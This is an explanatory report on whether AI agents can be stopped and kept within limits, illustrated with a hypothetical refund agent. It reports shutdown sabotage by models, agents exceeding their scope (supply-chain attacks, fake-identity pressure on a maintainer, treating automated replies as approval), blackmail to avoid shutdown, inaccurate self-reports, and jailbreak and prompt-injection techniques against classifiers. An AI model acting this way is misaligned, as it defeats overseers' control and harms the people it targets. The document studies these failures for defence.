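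The state of a car on a straight road consists of two numbers, its position and speed. The driver's input directly changes only the speed, but the speed changes the position, so the driver can reach any combination of the two. If the state also included the position of a second car that the pedals don't affect, the rank would be too low and the system would not be controllable.

Control theory's requirement is stricter than the one in TS 8200 because it covers every state. The shop doesn't want anyone to be able to steer the agent into paying every customer $200. It only needs a reliable way to bring the agent into a few safe states. Control theory is less strict in another respect, because it doesn't require that an observer can work out the state from the system's outputs. That is a separate property called observability, and a system can be controllable without it. ISO/IEC include a visible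 state in their conditions because a controller has to know when to intervene.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also separate control over a system's inner state from control over its output, and say that people usually want the latter. For the refund agent, that means control over payments, whatever happens inside the model. They add that such control is not enough for safety, because the people in control often make unsafe choices.

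### What human oversight adds

ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Oversight also needs a competent person with enough time and authority to use the controls. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists monitoring information, two-way communication links and a qualified human operator as the key requirements for remote control. The information and the links correspond closely to the two conditions in TS 8200, but a system can meet both conditions with no operator present.

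Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that probably doesn't include a refund agent. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or reverse its decisions. A "stop" button or similar procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The law also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. AESIA gives the example of an insulin pump whose faulty sensor leads it to propose a wrong dose. A stop button would not help in this case, because no doctor has checked the dose and the patient takes it without knowing it is wrong.

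Time is often the scarcest resource. An employee who spends one minute on each refund can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If the agent pays 3,000 refunds a day, the shop would need more than six people to check them all, and the agent would save it little. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) find it unclear how a company can meet such demands in a system built to save money through autonomous decisions. They also report a European Commission expert group's view that intensive testing can make up for weak supervision. Testing can do this only for mistakes that testers anticipate.

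Having a person in the loop does not guarantee control either. In *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, a study of oversight and technical standards, Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) note that human control can be counterproductive where the machine is better at checking itself. They also observe that earlier European law required human control without defining its limits or tools. The AI Act is more explicit, but it leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Two draft standards address human oversight. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* extends TS 8200 and was at the committee stage in December 2024. Part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European standards bodies CEN/CENELEC covers oversight for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

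### The argument that capable AI cannot be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot keep control of a sufficiently capable AI, however well they design the controls. In his 2020 paper on controllability, he distinguishes four kinds of control, which Brcic and Yampolskiy also define. Under explicit control, the system carries out orders literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them. Under aligned control, it also tries to infer what the person intended. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the person in the long run.

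Yampolskiy sees no safe position on this scale, because the more a system protects people from their own bad orders, the less they control it. Suppose the shop's owner orders the agent to "make sure no customer complains". Under explicit control, the agent might refund everyone or delete the complaints. Under delegated control, it might do something sensible, but it would be following its own judgement, and the owner could not insist on anything else.

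He supports the conclusion with results about the limits of prediction and verification. The argument needs three premises: people cannot fully predict, understand or verify a system much more capable than they are; they cannot guarantee control without that knowledge; and control must be guaranteed because a single failure could be irreversible.

He also argues that no system can follow every possible order. A system ordered to "disobey" cannot comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This is correct but has little bearing on a stop button, because TS 8200 requires a system to carry out feasible control instructions, and "stop" contains no contradiction. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the proof of uncontrollability as not rigorous and as holding under "degenerate conditions", which probably refers to cases like this one.

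The step from the first premise to the second is also open to objection. A person can stop a machine without predicting what it would have done. For example, someone can cut the power to a chess computer without knowing its next move. In the table in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, the entry most relevant to a stop button is the claim that AI systems cannot be made interruptible. The survey lists this claim as unproven, with results only under limited assumptions.

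The survey also lists the law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics that limits how far a simple controller can reduce the variety of a complex system's outputs. The law assumes that different disturbances still lead to different outcomes when the controller's response stays the same. A payment service that refuses everything breaks this assumption, because all of the agent's requests then have the same result. The law therefore does not prove that a person with one button can never control a system with millions of possible actions.

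These replies work only if the system can't get around its control points. A refund agent can move money only through a single service that the shop controls. A more capable system with access to many networks might find a route that has no control point, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped their isolated environment. It might also persuade the controller not to press the button, or do irreversible harm before anyone notices. Yampolskiy's argument is more convincing as a warning about such systems than as a proof.

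Yampolskiy's third premise is a judgement about acceptable risk, which mathematics cannot settle. A shop can accept a stop command that fails once in a thousand times because it can bear the loss. That failure rate might be far too high if a failure could cause large-scale, irreversible harm to people. Someone who accepts the premise could reasonably conclude that nobody should build the system, even though no theorem shows that the stop command will fail.

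## Do current AI agents stop and stay within their limits?

In published tests, current agents nearly always stop when their instructions clearly give stopping priority over the task. They are less reliable at staying within their authorised scope (the systems and actions the operator has permitted). Several of the most capable models of 2026 went outside that scope in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and in one of them the newest model did so most often.

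These results describe how models behave, which is only part of controllability. A shop can still control an agent whose model ignores a stop command if the payment service refuses the agent's requests.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies how AI agents behave, gave models a series of maths problems in a simulated computer environment. The models used a command to request each problem, and partway through they received a warning that the next request would shut the computer down. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown in the first version of the experiment, sometimes even when Palisade had told it in advance to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged the shutdown less often.

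A later version of Palisade's test covered thirteen models and varied the instructions. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions after the warning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%, but telling it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

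### The reply from Google DeepMind

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, suspected that it was unclear to the models which instruction took priority. The user had also asked for answers, which a model couldn't submit if it complied with the shutdown. The two researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

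| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task | 100% |

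They also ran o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, at least 500 times in each of the last three conditions. Both complied every time.

The 7% immediate compliance rate makes the model look more defiant than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other response as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early or save them. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its rates of 88% to 95% are not directly comparable with their 93% failure rate.

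The model's written reasoning supports their explanation. When Gemini had received advance notice and still failed to comply, its reasoning always mentioned needing to finish its task or avoid losing its work. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Some of the disobedience may therefore have occurred because the model treated the message as a trick.

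Palisade found that clearer instructions did not completely remove the resistance to shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and found that it worked less well than theirs. One difference is that Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes responded to the shutdown message by issuing no commands, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown.

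By the rule of three, a perfect score over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%, and this bound applies only to the instructions and environment tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that resistance could return in a modified version.

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that the experiments support warnings of catastrophe. They used a single, harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models. But three models resisted most of the time when the instructions were less clear, as they would be if an operator forgot to say which instruction comes first.

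Both sides now largely agree that the models were trying to finish their task, and that the experiments don't show a general wish to survive. They disagree about how reassuring this is. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model which treats a shutdown as an obstacle is already reasoning in the way that people worry about. A clear instruction outweighs that reasoning in one case, but nobody can write such an instruction for every case. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the reasoning applied only to the task at hand, so the experiment was no evidence of a broader drive. The post still describes the behaviour as an accident risk, because users can't easily specify what a model should do in every situation.

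The refund agent could easily face the same conflict. If its prompt says "answer every email before the end of the day" and an employee tells it to stop at four o'clock, the agent has two valid instructions that contradict each other. The shop should therefore say in the prompt that an instruction to stop takes priority.

The main tests of 2026 models have measured whether agents stay within their limits rather than whether they stop when told to, so the 100% figure may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Mythos 5. In July 2026, AISI had to stop agents built on newer models. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of an alert, but it did this from outside, without asking the agents to cooperate. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

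### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet across 122 runs with seven models. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability, and agents had to break into connected systems and retrieve a piece of secret text. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm.

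| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence of a stable 21% rate than nine separate decisions would be. The 44 clean runs are also limited evidence, because even if they were independent, the true rate could still be about 7%.

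OpenAI (2026) explains that the prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but didn't specify how agents could use the internet, which AISI had made available so that they could download tools. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think these flaws fully explain why agents went outside the scope, because some did so even when they had everything they needed.

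Models had exceeded their scope before this incident. A week earlier, AISI had published a study of cheating, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model attempted this at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The July runs differed mainly in that the agents could reach real people.

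AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up on 23 October. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's actions up to the attack and let it continue. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026), these edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. When AISI asked, the model often agreed that going ahead would cause harm, and then went ahead. It sometimes justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, because random confusion would produce errors in both directions.

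Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point in the record. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than the 21% because it is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point, and most runs never did. The comparison with the other models is more informative, since they started from the same situation and usually did not attack.

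### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack even though supply-chain targets were out of scope. In such an attack, an attacker corrupts software that the target relies on. The test took place in a simulation that had no internet connection and was based partly on what AISI had learned from earlier incidents. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* notes that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts.

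Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then tightened the instructions to permit attacks only on a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator's automatic replies could easily cause the same problem. If the refund agent asks whether it may exceed the $200 limit and receives the out-of-office reply "please do whatever you think is best", it may treat that as a yes. Permission should therefore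 come through a separate channel that only authorised staff can use, and silence or a vague answer should count as a refusal.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also reports that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or circumvent controls. Both sets of results can be correct because they come from different tasks. One model can score 0% on one scope test and 29.2% on another, so a buyer learns little from a single figure. On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar caution to its safety report, writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish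 reliability across settings.

AISI regards the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its test. A model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely because nobody can be hurt, or less freely because it expects to be evaluated. The first possibility is less reassuring after the October follow-up on Mythos 5, because that model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated.

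### What testing without safeguards can show

In both the July runs and the Astra simulations, AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking activity. These filters don't change the model's weights, so the attacks are evidence of what the model will try. The tests are less informative about the product that customers use, where an attack's success also depends on how often the filters miss it.

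If, for example, a filter blocked 95% of such attacks, and each run that ended in an attack contained one attempt, a rate of 29.2% would fall to about 1.5%. If the agent made ten independent attempts in each of those runs, it would get past the filter at least once in about 40% of them, and the overall rate would be about 12%. AISI did not measure how many attacks a filter would block or how many attempts an agent would make, so nobody can convert the 29.2% into a rate for the public version.

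The results apply more directly in two situations. The first is when researchers and some trusted partners run models with reduced safeguards, as in the July incident and four earlier incidents that Anthropic reviewed. The second is when no filter exists for a task. For example, a cyber classifier is built to detect hacking, so it would not flag a refund agent that pays an unauthorized refund.

The newest test, published in December 2026, measured only the models' ability to attack a network. The network was their assigned target, so breaking into it did not exceed their scope. GPT-6 Astra took control of the hardened simulated company network in all 11 runs that ran to completion, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI gave the models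 no internet access this time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security staff were defending the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

Ability still affects how much a breach of scope matters, because a weak model that attacks the wrong target usually fails. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of 15.4 hours per successful run, at a cost of $168, which leaves plenty of time to find a route the operator didn't foresee.

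### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra, news came that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and its reports of what it had done were less accurate than its predecessor's. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

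The model had also made progress against what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope and still have it push through obstacles. If the refund agent's payment tool returns an error, a lazy agent gives up and leaves the customer waiting, while a persistent one may issue the refund another way, such as through store credit that nobody authorised. A test that measures only completed refunds would favour the persistent agent, so the shop should count both completed tasks and breaches of scope in the same runs.

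OpenAI's decision to pause the release shows that a developer can make staying within scope a condition for release. It is hard to judge how strict that condition was without a failure rate and the threshold OpenAI applied. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that got past OpenAI's network restrictions during training on 20 September.

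### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

An agent may cross a limit because its instructions were unclear. It may understand the limit but break it because its training rewarded finishing the task. Or it may tend to resist control, even when resisting doesn't help with the task. These three causes call for different remedies and would produce different results in experiments.

| Experiment | Unclear instructions | Training that rewards finishing | Tendency to resist |
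|---|---|---|---|
| State the limit so clearly that the agent can repeat it correctly | Breaches stop | Breaches continue on hard tasks | Breaches continue |
| Order a stop after the task is finished | Agent obeys | Agent obeys | Agent resists |
| Train a copy of the model with less reward for finishing | Little change | Fewer breaches | Little change |

Unclear instructions explain most of the shutdown results, since resistance disappeared or nearly disappeared once the instructions gave shutdown top priority. Unclear instructions explain the scope results less well. Astra occasionally attacked outside targets after AISI had narrowed the scope in writing, and Mythos 5 continued after acknowledging the harm. The Mythos 5 experiment isn't conclusive, because AISI changed what the model knew about its target. A stricter test would add an explicit ban on contacting anyone outside the network.

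The scope results fit better with the explanation that training rewards agents for finishing tasks. The agents went outside their limits in pursuit of the assigned goal, often when the task was hard or seemed impossible, and GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at respecting scope as it became more persistent. This is only a correlation, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. An experiment that trained copies of one model and varied only the reward for finishing would provide much stronger evidence, but only the developer can run it on a commercial model.

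The theoretical argument that agents will tend to resist shutdown is that an agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on. Thorstad objects that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these may outweigh the advantage of staying on. He also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which states that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the expected outcome of staying on will reliably try to prevent shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model that has learned to treat such interference as wrong.

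The experimental evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always allowed a shutdown after finishing their task, and with clear instructions they also allowed themselves to be wiped and replaced. A strong tendency to resist should have appeared in at least one of these conditions. But Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In related scenarios, the threat of replacement alone sometimes led to blackmail, even when replacement didn't conflict with the model's assigned goal. Unclear instructions and a reward for finishing the task don't easily explain this behavior. However, the model may have treated the scenario as a test because the secret was so convenient.

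The shop can run the first two experiments on its own agent. It can ask the agent to state its refund limit, then send it cases where the only quick way to satisfy the customer is to exceed that limit. It can also tell the agent to stop, once with emails still waiting and once with an empty inbox. If the agent exceeds a limit it has just stated correctly, rewriting the prompt again is unlikely to be enough.

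## How can a vulnerability in a model be repaired?

A developer can repair a vulnerability by changing the model's weights, and an operator can often stop attackers from exploiting it by changing the software and settings around the model. Changes around the model take minutes to weeks and usually have predictable effects. Changes to the weights usually take longer, can alter unrelated behaviour, and require access to the weights. To choose between them, engineers first need to know which part of the system caused the bad outcome.

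### Finding the part that failed

The cause of a fraudulent refund can lie in the model's weights, the prompt, a data source, a tool or a permission. Engineers can find it by replaying the case on a copy of the system and changing one part at a time.

| Source of the fault | What the replay shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The agent obeys the forged note under several differently worded prompts | A filter now, and further training by the developer |
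| Prompt | The payments stop when engineers delete "be generous to loyal customers" | Rewrite the line |
| Data source | The agent decides correctly once someone corrects the order record | Correct the records and the program that writes them |
| Tool | The payment service accepts a forbidden request that an engineer sends directly | Patch the service |
| Permission | Every part works as configured, but the settings allow more than the job requires | Narrow the settings |

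Because the model's output varies, engineers need to know how often the original attack works before they can interpret a replay. If an email succeeds 3% of the time, 25 replays have a 47% chance of producing no payment even if the engineers' change had no effect. If it succeeds 72% of the time, three replays without a payment are good evidence that the change made a difference.

Several parts of a system often contribute to a failure. When the customer hid a note in white letters, the email program passed on text that no person could see, the model followed it, and the settings let one customer receive nine refunds at once. A daily limit of $200 per customer would have cut that day's loss from $1,710 to $190. Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of the shortcuts and weak design choices that cause problems later in AI systems. They sorted the causes into seven classes, most of which lie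 outside the model, such as data, architecture, daily operation and documentation.

### Permissions, patches and prompts

The fastest repair is usually to narrow a permission. The shop can lower the agent's refund limit from $200 to $50 in a few minutes, and nobody can raise it again by email. But staff then have to approve every refund above $50. If the agent pays 3,000 refunds a day and 40% of them exceed $50, staff have 1,200 more refunds to approve, which takes 20 hours a day at one minute each. The shop can also remove a tool. Without the tool for changing bank details, the agent can't redirect a refund to a thief's account, but customers who change banks have to call the shop.

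A software patch corrects ordinary code, for example by adding the missing check for duplicate refunds to the payment service. Even this simple fix can block valid refunds if the check compares order numbers. A customer who returns a lamp one week and its shade the next should get two refunds on one order, so the check has to compare items instead. Engineers can also make the email program delete text that a person couldn't see. This would have stopped the note in white letters, but not a forged note in black text.

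Allahbakhsh and colleagues also recommend isolating untrusted data and asking a person to confirm high-impact decisions. The shop could isolate the emails by using a separate model, with no access to payments, to read each one and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. The agent would then receive only the form. A customer could still lie about the reason, but the form has no room for instructions. However, staff would have to handle any request that doesn't fit the form.

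Adding a line to the prompt, such as "ignore orders in emails", is as quick as setting a new permission but less reliable, because the model may not always follow it. For example, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets after AISI narrowed its instructions.

### Input and output classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts material into categories, in this case "allow" and "block". Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. They guard against jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language description of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). They use it to generate many artificial examples, with which they train one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs. The output classifier checks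 the answer while the model is still writing it. When a new threat appears, developers can change the constitution and generate new examples without retraining the guarded model.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. When Anthropic later offered rewards for breaking the system, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

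Further tests revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. These attacks made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

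In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the question. It was more accurate but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the exchange classifier.

Third, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. While a model reads and writes, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small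 separate classifier. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not count as harmful. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the exchange is blocked.

In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

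| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

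The reduction in compute is large and well supported. The evidence for better security is weaker because the testers found so few jailbreaks. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, a difference at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The 87% drop in refusal rate that Anthropic reports is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. The last system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the first system in the table, and the two systems in between refused less often than the last one.

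Testers have since found ways around these classifiers too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes an attack that got nearly all of its harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on three Anthropic models, with little loss in the models' capabilities.

A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later review of these chats and related transcripts flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most of those came from Anthropic's teams or from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse.

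Anthropic has since added a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, on one model the monitor catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 100 in a million conversations were harmful and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. That accuracy may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to investigate, which is all Anthropic uses the monitor for, but the flags would be a poor basis for blocking users.

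The shop would need its own classifier for forged refund instructions. If that classifier wrongly stopped 0.05% of emails, it would hold up five of the 10,000 that arrive each day, and at 0.38% it would hold up 38.

### Rapid response

In rapid response, developers use a language model to rewrite a few observed attacks in many ways, for example with other names, stories or languages, and then train a classifier on these variants to filter out similar attacks. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues gave their system one example of each attack strategy. Their best method reduced the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for less familiar variants. The method can't stop the first attack of a new kind, and it depends on someone noticing that attack.

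Anthropic made a similar repair in June 2026 to Claude Fable 5, a public model that shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so another attack could work much more often.

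The model was unavailable for 19 days, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026). This is a poor estimate of how long the technical repair took, because Anthropic was also negotiating the removal of export controls that the US government had placed on the model after learning of the report. Anthropic said the danger was small because every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

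Even before the repair, Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" the day after the launch, and the system switched him to a weaker model. A day later, Fable 5 answered normally. Switching to a weaker model is less disruptive than refusing, and the shop could similarly forward suspicious emails to staff.

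### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the model itself more resistant. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, then adjust the weights so that it responds correctly to them. The usual mathematical form is a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an ordinary input such as a customer's email, and y for the correct response. The attacker's change to the email is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as adding a note of up to 200 words. The loss, L, measures how far the model's response is from y. The inner max finds the change that causes the worst response. E averages this worst loss over the training emails, and the outer min finds the weights that minimize this average. For an email about a broken lamp, the correct response might be one $40 refund, whatever note the attacker adds.

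Adversarial training repairs a model by training it on inputs that make it fail. For text, nobody can reliably find the worst input, because there are too many possible inputs to check. Developers instead use an attack program to search for bad ones, and the model may mostly learn to resist that program's attacks. The search also adds to the computing that training requires. If the program takes seven steps to find each attack, and each step uses about as much computing as a training step, training takes roughly eight times as much computing.

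The method can also reduce performance on ordinary inputs. Madry, Makelov and colleagues tested it on image recognition in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. A refund agent repaired this way might similarly treat any email that mentions the payments team as an attack.

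### Model editing and unlearning

Model editing directly changes a small part of a model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues identified calculations that a model used to recall a fact, then altered the weights so that it gave a different answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Editing is much faster than retraining and works best on a narrow target. The agent's habit of obeying emails is a poor target because it is hard to separate from following the shop's own instructions.

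Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, while leaving the rest of the model intact. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced one method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), training a model so that its activations became meaningless on dangerous text but stayed nearly the same on ordinary text. The model's score on hazardous biology questions with four possible answers fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on general knowledge fell by only one percentage point.

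Dangerous knowledge was still largely present in models after unlearning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous abilities. Unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so unlearning must have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts targeted for removal, and the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the others. Unlearning is therefore more useful for a model that users can access only through a company's service than for one whose weights they can fine-tune.

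Leaving the dangerous text out of the original training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Repairing an existing model this way means retraining it from the beginning.

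### Full retraining and rollback

Full retraining is the most thorough way to remove the effects of bad data, if developers can find that data. It may also be the only reliable way to remove a backdoor. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) says developers should consider the risk that backdoors are intractable to remove.

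The cost of retraining a model from scratch depends mainly on its size. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens needs about 2 × 10^22 calculations. At 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, a plausible speed for a modern AI chip, this takes about 14,000 chip-hours, or $42,000 at $3 an hour. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, would cost 10,000 times as much, or about $420 million. These figures exclude staff and safety training. Retraining also produces new weights, which may introduce new vulnerabilities.

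A rollback returns the system to an earlier version, which can take only minutes if the operator has kept that version. It is useful when an update caused the problem. However, it also brings back the old version's vulnerabilities, and that version may not work with tools or data formats that engineers have since changed.

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it just as quickly. Willison (2026), a programmer, was sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute when Anthropic suspended it. He got a normal answer to one message, and for the next, 61 seconds later, he got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8.

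### Automated researchers

Finding a training method that repairs a vulnerability usually takes researchers many rounds of trial and error. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that makes such repairs with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested automated repair on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

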